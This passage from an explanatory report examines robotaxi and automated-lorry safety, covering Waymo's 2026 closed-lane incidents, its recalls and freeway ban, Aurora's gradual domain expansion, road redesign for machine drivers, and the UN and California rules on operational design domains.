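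California's first permit for Cruise's paid driverless rides limited the cars to 30 mph and to the hours between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 88 percent of Cruise's driverless crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 48 percent of Waymo's. Night driving may have raised Cruise's crash rate, and a count of all crashes does not measure severity. Still, slow streets and a small service area evidently didn't guarantee a low crash rate.

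Jang compares the mix of crashes because the mileage needed to calculate crash rates is missing. Among the more severe rear-end crashes, automated vehicles from all operators hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. With Waymo excluded, the ratio was 14 to 100, but the confidence interval ran from 0 to 45. These ratios suggest that other companies' vehicles also seldom run into the car ahead. They cannot show whether those vehicles crash less often than human drivers, because a fleet with a low ratio could still have a high crash rate.

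### Separating the driver from the roads and speeds

Waymo's benchmark weights human driving by the places where the fleet drives, so the 82 percent reduction mostly leaves out any benefit from avoiding dangerous districts. It measures how the automated driver performs inside its domain but gives little indication of how much safety the domain itself adds.

The match is inexact, however, because a cell of 1.27 square kilometres can contain both a fast main road and quiet back streets, and Chen and colleagues lacked detailed traffic counts for local roads. Teoh and colleagues found that 48 percent of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes, or 10 percent if human crashes with no recorded speed limit are left out. Part of this gap comes from Teoh and colleagues' wider human benchmark. Without mileage for each speed limit,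 nobody can calculate how much the fleet gains from using slower streets.

Driving more slowly on the same streets probably helps too, but is unlikely to explain most of the difference. Under Nilsson's power model, the fleet would have to drive 58 percent slower than human drivers to cut injury crashes by 82 percent through lower speed alone.

Uber could separate these causes with an experiment, because passengers in Austin and Atlanta book through its app and can be sent either a Waymo or a human driver. It could randomly assign similar trips to a Waymo or to a person driving the same model of car on the same route. Any difference in crash rates would then come from the driver, including the driver's choice of speed. Fitting some of the human-driven cars with limiters that prevent speeding would show how much of the gain comes from obeying the speed limit.

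At Waymo's published rates for Austin, 5 million miles in each group would produce about 16 injury crashes with human drivers and 3 with Waymo, enough for a clear result. But if the limiters reduced injury crashes by 19 percent, as Nilsson's model predicts for a 10 percent drop in average speed, detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 120 million miles in each human group.

Even this experiment would keep every car inside Waymo's domain. To measure what the domain contributes, researchers would have to compare the same automated driver inside and outside its old limits. Human crash rates are a poor substitute for that comparison. According to Waymo, people in the 50 largest American urban areas are involved in fatal crashes 2.3 times as often per mile on surface streets as on freeways, yet Waymo started on surface streets. A road that is safer for people may be harder for an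 automated driver, and an operator can find out only by letting its vehicles drive there.

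## What has happened when the permitted conditions were widened?

Waymo's cars had driven on California freeways for years before they carried the public there (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). When Waymo opened freeway trips to some riders in November 2025, its cars would use a freeway only where that was "meaningfully faster" (eWeek, 2025, *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides in the US*). One new trip ran 45 miles (72 km) down US Route 101 from San Francisco to San Jose's airport, according to Police1. Freeway trips began in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and later expanded to Miami and Austin. A year after the opening, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state.

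### Thirteen entries into closed work zones

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway work zone, and five more such entries followed on 19 April, according to Waymo's federally required *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). An internal safety committee restricted freeway driving while the company improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that this restriction applied only in Phoenix.

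Cars in the San Francisco Bay Area kept operating, and on 18 May seven of them drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. He said it was going about 70 mph (113 km/h) in the closed lane, with vehicles ahead.

The Phoenix closures were planned, so Waymo could in principle have put them on its map beforehand. The Bay Area cars made a different mistake. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the work zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Better sensors would not correct the software's priorities, because a car can detect every cone and still treat the gap between two of them as safer than the traffic merging alongside.

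All 13 entries happened on just three dates. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistakes, so if one Waymo wrongly enters a closure, every Waymo that arrives before somebody notices may do the same. Human drivers also enter work zones by mistake, but one driver's mistake doesn't help much in predicting what the next driver will do.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and its safety board decided on 8 June to issue a recall. The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless freeway trips. Waymo owns all the cars and could update their software itself, so none had to visit a garage. The updates began on 16 June. The new software was better at recognising work zones, gave them more weight against other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be inside one. Waymo also changed how it identified planned closures and let remote staff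 help more.

Waymo says its return to freeways began on 25 June. Holt (2026) did not report it until 29 July, in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, so the return was probably gradual.

### Why a work zone matters when nobody is hurt

Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that the spring incidents involved no collisions or injuries. But work zones put people on foot on freeways, which are fairly safe because they normally have none.

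Suppose a car in a closed lane is doing 70 mph (113 km/h) when it detects a worker 60 metres ahead. With a half-second delay and hard braking on a dry road, it hits the worker at about 68 km/h, and Monfort and Mueller's curve gives an 86 percent risk of serious injury. If the car had slowed to 45 mph (72 km/h) at the first cone, it would have stopped in 39 metres. Slowing down inside a work zone was a valuable part of the June remedy because it limits the harm when a car has already entered a closed lane by mistake, but it only works if the car detects that it may be in a work zone.

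The people in the car are in danger too. Most of the roughly 900 people who die in American work zones each year are drivers and passengers, whose vehicles may hit a parked lorry, a paving machine or the end of a barrier.

Road crews also rearrange the lanes, sometimes for a single night. According to Fox News, work zones are hard for automated cars partly because these temporary layouts no longer match the map. The map may show an open lane where there is now a trench, and the software has to follow a row of cones instead.

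### The incidents of November 2026

On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which police cars hold back all the lanes behind them to clear the road ahead. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

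The DMV restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November and announced the restriction on 17 November. It found that driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering work zones despite earlier restrictions and fixes, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Before its driverless cars can return to freeways, Waymo has to show that they can detect and respond safely to work zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

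Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets as well. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin as the areas that had them. Trips on surface streets continued, as did freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car.

Waymo says that the Route 101 incident involved no collision or injury and that the episodes were "largely isolated". Its own recall documents make the second claim hard to accept. They list eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. That is 11 events in 40 days, all after the June remedy, compared with at least 13 in 38 days before it. The rate per mile may still have fallen if the fleet drove many more freeway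 miles in the autumn, but Waymo has not published the mileage.

The lack of collisions is weak evidence of safety. Even if the 24 events were independent, having no crashes among them would be consistent with a crash in as many as one in eight such events. Waymo also cites its low overall crash rate, but in January 2026 its published comparison with human drivers still covered only surface streets.

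On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. By Rivers's reading, each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes. At the end of November Waymo was still working on the remedy, and its cars are staying off freeways until it has one. The other concerns police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer who was then hidden from view. Waymo finished the update for this problem on 6 November, before filing the recall.

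### Eight recalls and the stated domain

Waymo has now recalled its automated driving software eight times.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two hit the same pickup truck, which was under tow at an odd angle |
| June 2024 | 672 | One hit a utility pole in an alley |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passed stopped school buses |
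| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for a flooded lane |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway work zones |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove into closed freeway lanes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Mishandled an officer's hand signals |

The number of vehicles recalled rose tenfold after Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), mainly because the fleet grew. A software fault usually affects every car running that software, so a larger recall does not imply a worse fault. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), for example, concerned software that Waymo had replaced six months earlier.

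The best guide to whether these conditions were outside the domain is the statement that the DMV approved, which Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) reproduces. It covers every type of road, every speed limit, all hours, and "all rain, fog, and other conditions". The only weather it excludes is widespread snow or ice on the road. The statement applies only in California, but it describes the same kind of car that Waymo runs elsewhere.

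School buses are inside this domain. American drivers must stop for a bus that is showing its flashing red lights and stop arm. In September 2025 a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for one, then drove on before the arm had folded back, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymos, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025).

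The recall covered only software released on or after 20 August 2025, which suggests that an update had introduced the fault. If so, the cars got worse at something inside their domain, although the written definition of that domain hadn't changed. Waymo had installed a fix on every affected car by 17 November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had failed, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after the fix was installed.

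**Flooded roads** are a less clear case. On faster roads, a Waymo could detect a lane that might be too deeply flooded to cross and slow down without stopping, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Since Waymo's domain includes all rain, it is hard to argue that it excludes the water rain leaves behind. The invented Northgate statement does exclude standing water, but a Northgate taxi would still have to detect the flood and stop before reaching it. The Waymo failed to stop, so a written exclusion would not have prevented the failure.

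Closed lanes raise a similar question of wording. Every long freeway has roadworks at some point, and staying out of them is part of driving there, as is obeying a police officer. In all these cases the car met something ordinary inside its domain and mishandled it. A lawyer might still say that the cars left their domain when they entered a coned-off lane, because the lane was not open to taxis.

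Waymo's domain is so broad that very little could fall outside it. Day to day, its cars are limited by what the company calls its operating parameters, which it can change for some or all of them at any time. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) reports that after the flood, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim measure. After the spring work-zone entries, it took its cars off freeways. The ability to withdraw a whole fleet from a type of road within a day is an advantage over human drivers, but Waymo took both measures after its cars had already made these mistakes on public roads.

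### Aurora's steps from dry daylight to night and rain

Aurora, an American developer of self-driving lorries, widened its domain more gradually. At the end of April 2025 it began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston, only by day and in good weather. By then its system had carried more than 10,000 loads over 3 million miles with a person supervising. Aurora had also completed a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe on that route.

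Aurora added night driving in July 2025. Its main public evidence was that its long-range lidar, which supplies its own light, could detect objects in the dark more than 450 metres away. A loaded lorry doing 65 mph (105 km/h) needs about 155 metres to stop if it starts braking after half a second and slows at 3 m/s². A dark object may be much harder to detect than a reflective one, but the lorry could still stop in time if the detection range were halved.

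Rain is harder to add because it both shortens the sensors' range and lengthens the stopping distance. If the same lorry could brake at only 2 m/s², it would need about 225 metres to stop. If rain also halved the lidar's range, the lorry could only just stop in time. Aurora added rain, fog and strong wind to its permitted conditions early in 2026, after about 250,000 driverless miles with no collisions that it attributed to its system.

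When a company changes one condition on a route it already knows, it can trace a new kind of error to that change. Waymo's freeway opening instead introduced new roads, higher speeds and new kinds of closure at the same time, in three metropolitan areas.

Still, Aurora's record doesn't show that its method works better. Driving 250,000 miles without a collision is consistent with a true collision rate as high as one every 83,000 miles. Aurora had only a handful of driverless lorries in 2025, so they passed few closures compared with a fleet of thousands. From May 2025 an observer sat in the driver's seat at the request of the lorry's manufacturer, Paccar, although Aurora said the observer did not drive. The company has published mileages and sensor ranges, but little of the testing on which it based each step.

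### Finding errors before widening a domain

Waymo also expanded in steps, testing on freeways for years before taking riders on them, and it still missed the work-zone problem. Human supervision of the tests may be one reason. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* explains that its trained drivers are more likely to take over in unusual traffic. They are right to do so, but supervised miles therefore contain the least direct evidence about the situations most likely to confuse the software. Engineers can simulate what the car would have done without the takeover, but the result is reliable only if the simulated cones and workers behave like real ones.

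Rare errors are also hard to find through test mileage alone. Suppose a car encounters a confusing closure once every 1,000 freeway miles and wrongly enters one in 100 of these closures. It would average one wrong entry per 100,000 miles, and a test of that length would have a 37 percent chance of finding none. But if 1,000 such cars each drove 50 freeway miles a day, there would be a wrong entry about every two days. A company that adds cars slowly after allowing them onto a new type of road would find the error while only a few cars could repeat it.

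It could also test the closures directly. If a car handled 300 closures without entering one, its engineers could be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below one in 100. They would need 300 different layouts, chosen to resemble those that road crews set out, because the same software will probably respond much the same way each time to the same cones. They would also have to repeat the test with each major software release, since an update can introduce a fault on roads where the cars already have permission to drive, as one apparently did with school buses.

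## Can roads be redesigned for machine drivers?

Waymo responded to each of its recalls by changing its cars' software, not the roads. Metro operators, mining companies and the builders of a shuttle near Rotterdam changed the surroundings instead, mainly by keeping other people out of the vehicles' way.

### Tracks, guideways and mines

The first fully automated metro line opened in 1981. UITP, the international association of public transport operators and authorities, reports in *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) that 60 cities had at least one by the end of 2023. These lines totalled 2,279 km, or 11 percent of the world's metro length. Metros suit automation because even the lines with drivers have an exclusive right of way, so the control system doesn't need to predict what cyclists will do. Signalling keeps the trains apart. The weak point is the platform, where the public stands next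 to the track.

Most automated metro lines protect the platform edge with screen doors that open only when a train is in place. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* (2020) found them at 77 percent of stations on such lines. The main alternative is equipment that detects a person on the track and stops the train. This has a much smaller safety margin, because a train entering a station at 60 km/h and braking at 1.2 m/s² needs about 116 metres to stop.

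Serious accidents on driverless metros are rare but do happen. In May 2021 a driverless train in Kuala Lumpur collided head-on with an empty one, injuring more than 200 people. The empty train had developed a fault, and an employee was driving it manually in the wrong direction.

A road shuttle can also have its own track. *Driverless electric vehicles at Businesspark Rivium near Rotterdam (the Netherlands)* (Boersma, Mica and colleagues, 2018) describes the ParkShuttle, which has linked a metro station to a business park since 1999. Six small buses run along a 1.8 km lane at up to 32 km/h with no staff on board. They find their position from magnets placed every four metres in the asphalt, and barriers hold back other traffic at the crossings. The first buses stopped for pigeons and windblown newspapers. On the second generation, the builder added another laser scanner and adjusted the settings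 so that the buses ignored both but still braked for people. This braking is necessary because skaters use the lane for its smooth asphalt and cyclists take the bridge as a shortcut.

In December 2005, two empty ParkShuttle buses collided on a single-lane bridge. A bus had lost contact with the control system and stopped on the bridge, as intended, because a bus without contact may not enter the next section of track. An operator then released the section by hand so that another bus could use it, but did so twice, and two buses entered from opposite ends. The bridge curved more sharply than the specification allowed, so neither bus detected the other in time. Two vehicles approaching each other need twice the clear distance of one approaching a fixed obstacle. If each was doing 32 km/h and could brake at 2.5 m/s² after half a second, they had to detect each other at least 40 metres apart.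 Boersma and colleagues report no other accidents up to 2018.

Open-pit mine roads are harder to keep clear than a guideway, because graders, water carts and repair crews have to work on the same roads as the haul trucks. ISO 17757, the international safety standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, addresses this with designated operating zones and control over who enters them. At the large iron ore mines of Western Australia, vehicles with drivers carry equipment that reports their position to the trucks' control system. A loaded truck can weigh 400 tonnes, so slowing it would do little to protect a person it ran over, and the mine has to rely on keeping people away.

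In August 2014, an autonomous truck at one of these mines turned across the path of a water cart, and the two collided. The cart's driver, who had minor injuries, was allowed to be there but did not know where the truck would turn.

Separation had kept outsiders out of the systems in Kuala Lumpur, in Rotterdam and at the mine. The people involved were employees with a good reason to enter the system or override it. A closed system still depends on people following procedures, but it involves far fewer people than a public road, and their employer can train them.

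Moving the ParkShuttle off its guideway has proved difficult. In January 2018, ITS International's *2getthere expands driverless system to run on Rotterdam’s public roads* reported a plan to run the shuttles in ordinary traffic without a steward. Boersma and colleagues expected the public stretch, about 300 metres long, to open in 2020. New vehicles entered service at the end of 2022, but *Rivium*, the current account of the system by its builder, 2getthere, still describes six vehicles on dedicated guideways.

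### An equipped lane on Interstate 94

Michigan is trying a much weaker form of separation. On three miles (5 km) of Interstate 94 west of Detroit, the state and the company Cavnue have converted the left lane to what they call a technology-enabled express lane. Flexible posts divide it from the middle lane, and poles in the median carry cameras, radar and radios. According to Axios' *First look* (2024), the equipment reports on traffic, weather, potholes and obstacles.

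The lane is open to all drivers except those of semi-trailers. Michigan Public (2024) reports that it communicates with Level 2 cars, whose drivers still have to watch the road, so it has little to do with driverless operation so far. The Michigan Department of Transportation's project page, *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle (CAV) Corridor Project*, lists spring 2024 as the start of the pilot and December 2025 as its expected end, but gives no results.

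The plan is to extend the lane to about 39 miles (63 km), from Ann Arbor to Detroit. Cavnue (2024) announced a commercial agreement with the state to complete it, and the project received federal environmental approval in 2025 (CDLLife, *Project to build connected and automated express lane on I-94*). MDOT's FAQ, *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle Corridor Project*, says that all vehicles could use the lane at first. Once enough connected and automated vehicles were using it, the state might reserve it for them and charge a toll, for which it would need federal permission. Cavnue has paid for the design work, and MDOT expects private money to pay for construction.

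Reserving the lane too early would make traffic worse for everyone else. Suppose a motorway has three equally busy lanes in each direction, and 10 percent of the vehicles qualify for the reserved one. The other 90 percent have to fit into two lanes, each of which then carries 35 percent more traffic than before. Traffic in those lanes would return to its earlier level only when about a third of all vehicles qualified. The separation would also be partial, because the posts bend when a car hits them and the barrier line needs openings at least 2,000 feet (610 metres) long between junctions to let vehicles in and out.

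### Grading roads for automation

European road operators have instead sought to grade existing roads by the support they offer. Carreras (2018) and colleagues at a Spanish and an Austrian motorway company proposed Infrastructure Support for Automated Driving (ISAD), a scale meant to match SAE's levels for vehicles. An operator can give different grades to different stretches of the same road.

| Level | What the road operator provides |
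|---|---|
| A | Guidance to vehicles, such as a recommended speed, gap or lane |
| B | Live data on surrounding traffic from roadside sensors |
| C | Changing information in digital form, such as roadworks and variable speed limits |
| D | A digital map that includes the fixed signs |
| E | No digital support, so vehicles have to read the road for themselves |

AustriaTech, an Austrian government agency for transport technology, gives the example of a message that directs a vehicle to lane 2 because of a construction site 500 metres ahead in lane 1. The Austrian motorway operator has added the grades to its database, and Connected Automated Driving's *Infrastructure support levels for automated driving* suggests the operator could later raise or lower them as conditions change.

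The scheme came out of a European project called INFRAMIX, which tested its ideas largely in simulation. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, reports that adjusting the gaps between vehicles could improve traffic efficiency by more than 50 percent, and that delays at bottlenecks could fall by more than 14 percent even with few automated vehicles on the road. It also reports that recommending speeds to vehicles improved safety, but gives no figure.

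ISAD grades measure the information a road provides to automated vehicles, which is only part of what makes it safe. A rural road with excellent sensors could get an A even if it has no median barrier to prevent head-on collisions at 80 km/h, while a motorway with barriers on both sides but no digital equipment would get an E. Anyone using the grades to decide where automated vehicles should drive would also need to know how badly a driving error on each road could hurt someone.

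### Telling vehicles about conditions they cannot sense

A car with good sensors may detect fog only when it is almost in it, while the road authority may have a weather station 3 km ahead. *Distributed ODD awareness* is the idea that the car and the road authority should together determine whether the car is inside its operational design domain (ODD). Kotilainen explains that a traffic manager can supply data on conditions that the vehicle cannot measure itself, such as the weather or traffic flow farther along the road.

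Vreeswijk, Khastgir and colleagues (2023) worked out the details for European road authorities in *Implementation aspects of Distributed ODD attribute Value Awareness*. The authority sends a description of local conditions, and the vehicle compares it with its own domain and decides what to do, so the traffic centre does not switch automation on or off. This division is sensible because two vehicles on the same road may have different domains, and the traffic centre is unlikely to know either in detail.

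The main benefit is more time to respond. At 100 km/h, a warning 3 km before the fog gives a vehicle 108 seconds, while sensors that detect the fog at 100 metres give it less than 4. If a Level 3 car then allows its driver 10 seconds to take over, it will be about 180 metres into the fog when the handover ends. With the earlier warning, the driver can take over before reaching the fog, and a Level 4 vehicle can leave at the next exit or pick a better place to stop than its own lane.

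Road authorities can also keep vehicles from all stopping in the same place. Schindler, Coll and colleagues built prototypes for TransAID, a European project on stretches of road where many vehicles reach the limit of their domain together. If the drivers don't take over, the vehicles stop and block the road. One TransAID measure spreads the handovers over a longer distance, and another directs a vehicle that has to stop to a safe spot.

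Vreeswijk and colleagues describe four cases in detail: bad weather, roadworks, traffic jams and tunnels. These are written scenarios rather than road trials. *Traffic Management for Connected and Automated Driving*, also from the TM4CAD project, ranked the information that vehicles and road operators need. Carmakers and road authorities gave feedback on the ranking through a survey and workshops. In a Finnish presentation, Kulmala (2023), a member of the team, acknowledged that the four cases cover only a small part of what happens on roads. He thought data reliability was the central problem, because somebody has to be liable when the data is wrong.

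Missing data is as much of a problem as wrong data. A vehicle that receives no ice warning cannot tell whether the road is clear or the weather station has failed, unless the station also reports when there is no ice. The vehicle still needs a way to detect ice itself, or a rule for slowing down when the reports stop.

Roadworks are the most promising use because the road authority usually knows about them first. The US Department of Transportation has developed a common format, the Work Zone Data Exchange, that road authorities can use to publish where and when lanes are closed. But this information can be wrong if a crew starts late or puts its cones in a different place. Some arrow boards now transmit their position when a worker switches them on, which is better evidence of a closure than a schedule. Such a feed might have helped keep Waymo's cars out of planned closures in Phoenix, but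 less so in the Bay Area, where the software's priorities may have been at fault.

### Features that help people too

Median barriers protect both human and automated drivers, since neither can control oncoming drivers. Roundabouts also help both, although it can be hard for a machine to judge whether a circulating car is about to leave. Clear lane markings help both cameras and tired people driving at night.

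A cheaper change is to remove parked cars near pedestrian crossings. Since 2025, California has enforced a law against parking within 20 feet (6 metres) of the approach to a crosswalk. By the earlier braking formula, a vehicle that detects a person at 10 metres instead of 5 can travel about 60 percent faster and still stop in time. Human drivers need the clear view even more, because they react more slowly than the reaction time used in the formula.

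Magnets in the road help only vehicles built to detect them. They would be useful when snow hides the lane lines from cameras, but the United States has about 14 million km of traffic lanes, and equipping them all at the ParkShuttle's spacing would take about 3.5 billion magnets. Digital feeds offer some benefit to human drivers too, since a navigation app can pass on the same warnings. Roadside equipment can make a road slightly more dangerous, because a sensor pole in a median is one more thing to hit unless it stands behind a barrier.

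### Who should adapt?

The argument for changing roads starts from the limits of vehicles' own sensors. A vehicle relying on them has to pass a parked van very slowly to be sure of stopping if a child steps out from behind it, but a camera on a lamp post could warn the vehicle that the child is there. *Classification of Roadway Infrastructure and Collaborative Automated Driving System* argues more generally that intelligent roads can do things that vehicles cannot do alone, because of technical limits or cost.

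Adapting the road instead of the vehicle still costs money. For the second-generation ParkShuttle, the municipality invested €5 million and the transport company €1.8 million, or about €3.8 million per kilometre of route, including the vehicles. A metro carries enough passengers to justify such sums, but converting an existing line means replacing the signalling, altering or renewing the trains and fitting platform protection, according to International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*. The operator can recover the money within a decade if the work coincides with the replacement of old equipment.

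Roads also change more slowly than automated vehicles. Ulrich, Penttinen and colleagues drew up plans to 2040 for European road authorities, whereas Waymo can update its whole fleet in weeks. A road authority that installs equipment for today's vehicles may find that the next generation does not need it. Vreeswijk and colleagues report that authorities struggle to plan because developers publish little about what their systems can do, and outsiders regularly overestimate or underestimate those capabilities.

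Pedestrians have a more serious objection. Separation works on a metro because nobody needs to cross the track, but people live and shop on city streets. If a city fenced a street and provided a crossing every 200 metres, somebody halfway between two crossings would walk about 210 metres to reach a door 10 metres away. The historian Peter Norton has described how American motoring groups in the 1920s promoted the idea of "jaywalking" to move pedestrians out of the way of cars, and critics of automated driving have some grounds for fearing a repeat. In 2018 Andrew Ng, an AI researcher on the board of the self-driving company Drive.ai, argued that pedestrians should do their part by behaving lawfully and considerately around the vehicles, whereas Vision Zero would make the designers responsible for pedestrians' safety.

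Robotaxi developers generally say their vehicles need no special roads. They have a commercial reason to say so, since a company that depended on equipped streets could expand only as fast as cities installed the equipment. They also have a good safety reason, because radios fail, and a vehicle that needs a roadside signal to drive safely can't do so when the signal stops. Waymo's crash record on ordinary roads is strong evidence that cities don't need to rebuild their streets before admitting such vehicles. Alphabet has backed both approaches, though. It owns Waymo, and Axios describes Cavnue as a subsidiary of Alphabet's Sidewalk Infrastructure Partners.

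But a vehicle that can use an ordinary road may still be safer on a better one. Lower speeds, for example, would reduce the harm when a human driver runs into the back of a Waymo, a crash that better sensors on the Waymo can do little to prevent. A road authority unsure how automation will develop can start with barriers, lower speeds and clear views at crossings, which will be useful even if robotaxis never come to its roads.

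## Who sets the limits, and who can tighten them?

A public authority sets the speed limit on an ordinary road and can rebuild the road if drivers keep crashing. For an automated vehicle, the company that built it usually proposes the limits. Governments differ on whether anyone must approve that proposal and on what they can do if the limits prove too loose.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems. The rules come in two versions because countries belong to two agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for parties to a 1958 agreement, which include the European Union, Japan and South Korea. Under that agreement, a manufacturer needs an authority's approval before it can sell a type of vehicle. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for parties to a 1998 agreement.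 The United States, Canada and China have joined only the 1998 agreement. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that a country has to write the global regulation into its own law before it binds anyone there.

Regulation 185 cannot apply before late January 2027. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the rules would take effect about a month after the vote, which is too early for Regulation 185.

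UN Regulation 157, the older rule for lane keeping, fixes a top speed and minimum detection ranges. The new rules rely less on such pass-or-fail tests, a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). They rely more on a safety case, a safety management system and monitoring of vehicles in service.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a safety case as consisting of claims, arguments and evidence. The company that runs the invented Northgate taxis might claim that they are safe when it starts to rain heavily. It would argue that each taxi detects rain above 7.6 mm an hour and finds a place to stop before its braking distance exceeds the range of its sensors. The evidence might be measurements from the rain sensor, braking tests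 on wet asphalt and simulated cloudbursts. An assessor can challenge any part of this, for instance by asking whether anyone tested the sensor when it was dirty.

The safety management system concerns the company, not the vehicle. It covers, for example, who may approve a software release, how engineers hear about incidents and how the company checks its suppliers' work. Auditors examine it, and the company has to maintain it as long as the vehicles are in use.

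Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that, under the draft, the manufacturer itself describes the operational design domain. The manufacturer must validate the system across the whole domain with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. The system must manage handovers to a person and carry out a safe fallback when needed. The forum's 2024 guidelines, published to prepare for the rules, are more specific about exits. Under them, a system should recognise the boundaries of its domain, not switch on outside them and anticipate foreseeable exits, such as the end of a motorway.

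The manufacturer chooses the domain, and the approval authority judges whether the safety case supports it. This procedure doesn't fix how large a domain may be, but a manufacturer whose safety case doesn't support driving in fog has to exclude fog from the domain.

The draft's safety standard is that a system should perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade group for the American car industry, quotes this standard and objects that nobody can yet measure it. The objection has some force, because after the Santa Monica crash, Waymo and Koopman disagreed about whether a careful driver on the same street would have hit the girl.

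The Alliance also questions a requirement that a vehicle stay where it is after a collision unless a "road safety agent" directs it to move, because help may be far away in much of America. The requirement addresses what went wrong in San Francisco, when Cruise's robotaxi started moving again after its collision.

After approval, the manufacturer has to report serious events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required and submit safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues list operation outside the ODD among the events the manufacturer must report. These reports give regulators a record they have mostly lacked, but cars with a broad enough domain will rarely leave it. Waymo, for example, could argue that its cars were still within their Californian domain when they entered closed freeway lanes, because that domain includes every type of road. It might still have to report on other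 grounds, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

The rules also require that someone be able to switch off the automated system remotely and that it stay off until authorised to restart. In September 2026, British officials listed open questions about when a feature may be used again after an exit and how the vehicle should record the exit, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They also found requirements in Regulation 185 that had no matching provision for assessing them.

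### California's permit

California issues permits to companies and can change the terms. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised new rules on 28 April 2026. Robotaxi companies also need to satisfy the state's Public Utilities Commission, whose requirements did not change.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules, requires the company to identify its domain and certify that it designed the vehicles to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. The company must also list the conditions its vehicles cannot handle, explain how they detect bad weather and what they do when they leave the domain, and submit a description of its safety case, which the DMV may show to outside experts. The DMV approves the application if it is satisfied that the system does not pose an unreasonable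 risk.

Before getting a first permit, the maker of an ordinary car must test it for 50,000 miles in autonomous mode across the intended domain. Widening the domain later requires 25,000 miles. These distances are short for finding rare errors. If a car wrongly entered a closed lane once every 100,000 freeway miles, a test of 25,000 freeway miles would have a 78 percent chance of missing the error. The safety case therefore has to provide most of the assurance. For heavy lorries, which the state first admitted in 2026, a first permit requires 500,000 miles with a driver and another 500,000 without one, and many of these miles may be driven in other states.

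A company needs a new approval to add a type of road or a geographic area, remove a restriction such as one on weather, change its hours, or raise the vehicle's maximum speed *more than* 15 mph above the permitted limit. The speed condition is surprisingly loose, because a company with a 25 mph (40 km/h) limit could go to 40 mph (64 km/h) without this approval, though it would need one to operate an hour later. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, going from 25 to 40 mph raises a pedestrian's risk of serious injury in an unbraked collision from about 33 to 82 percent.

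Cities have little say in these limits. The company has to send local authorities its domain, its hours and a list of the roads it will use, but it does not need their consent.

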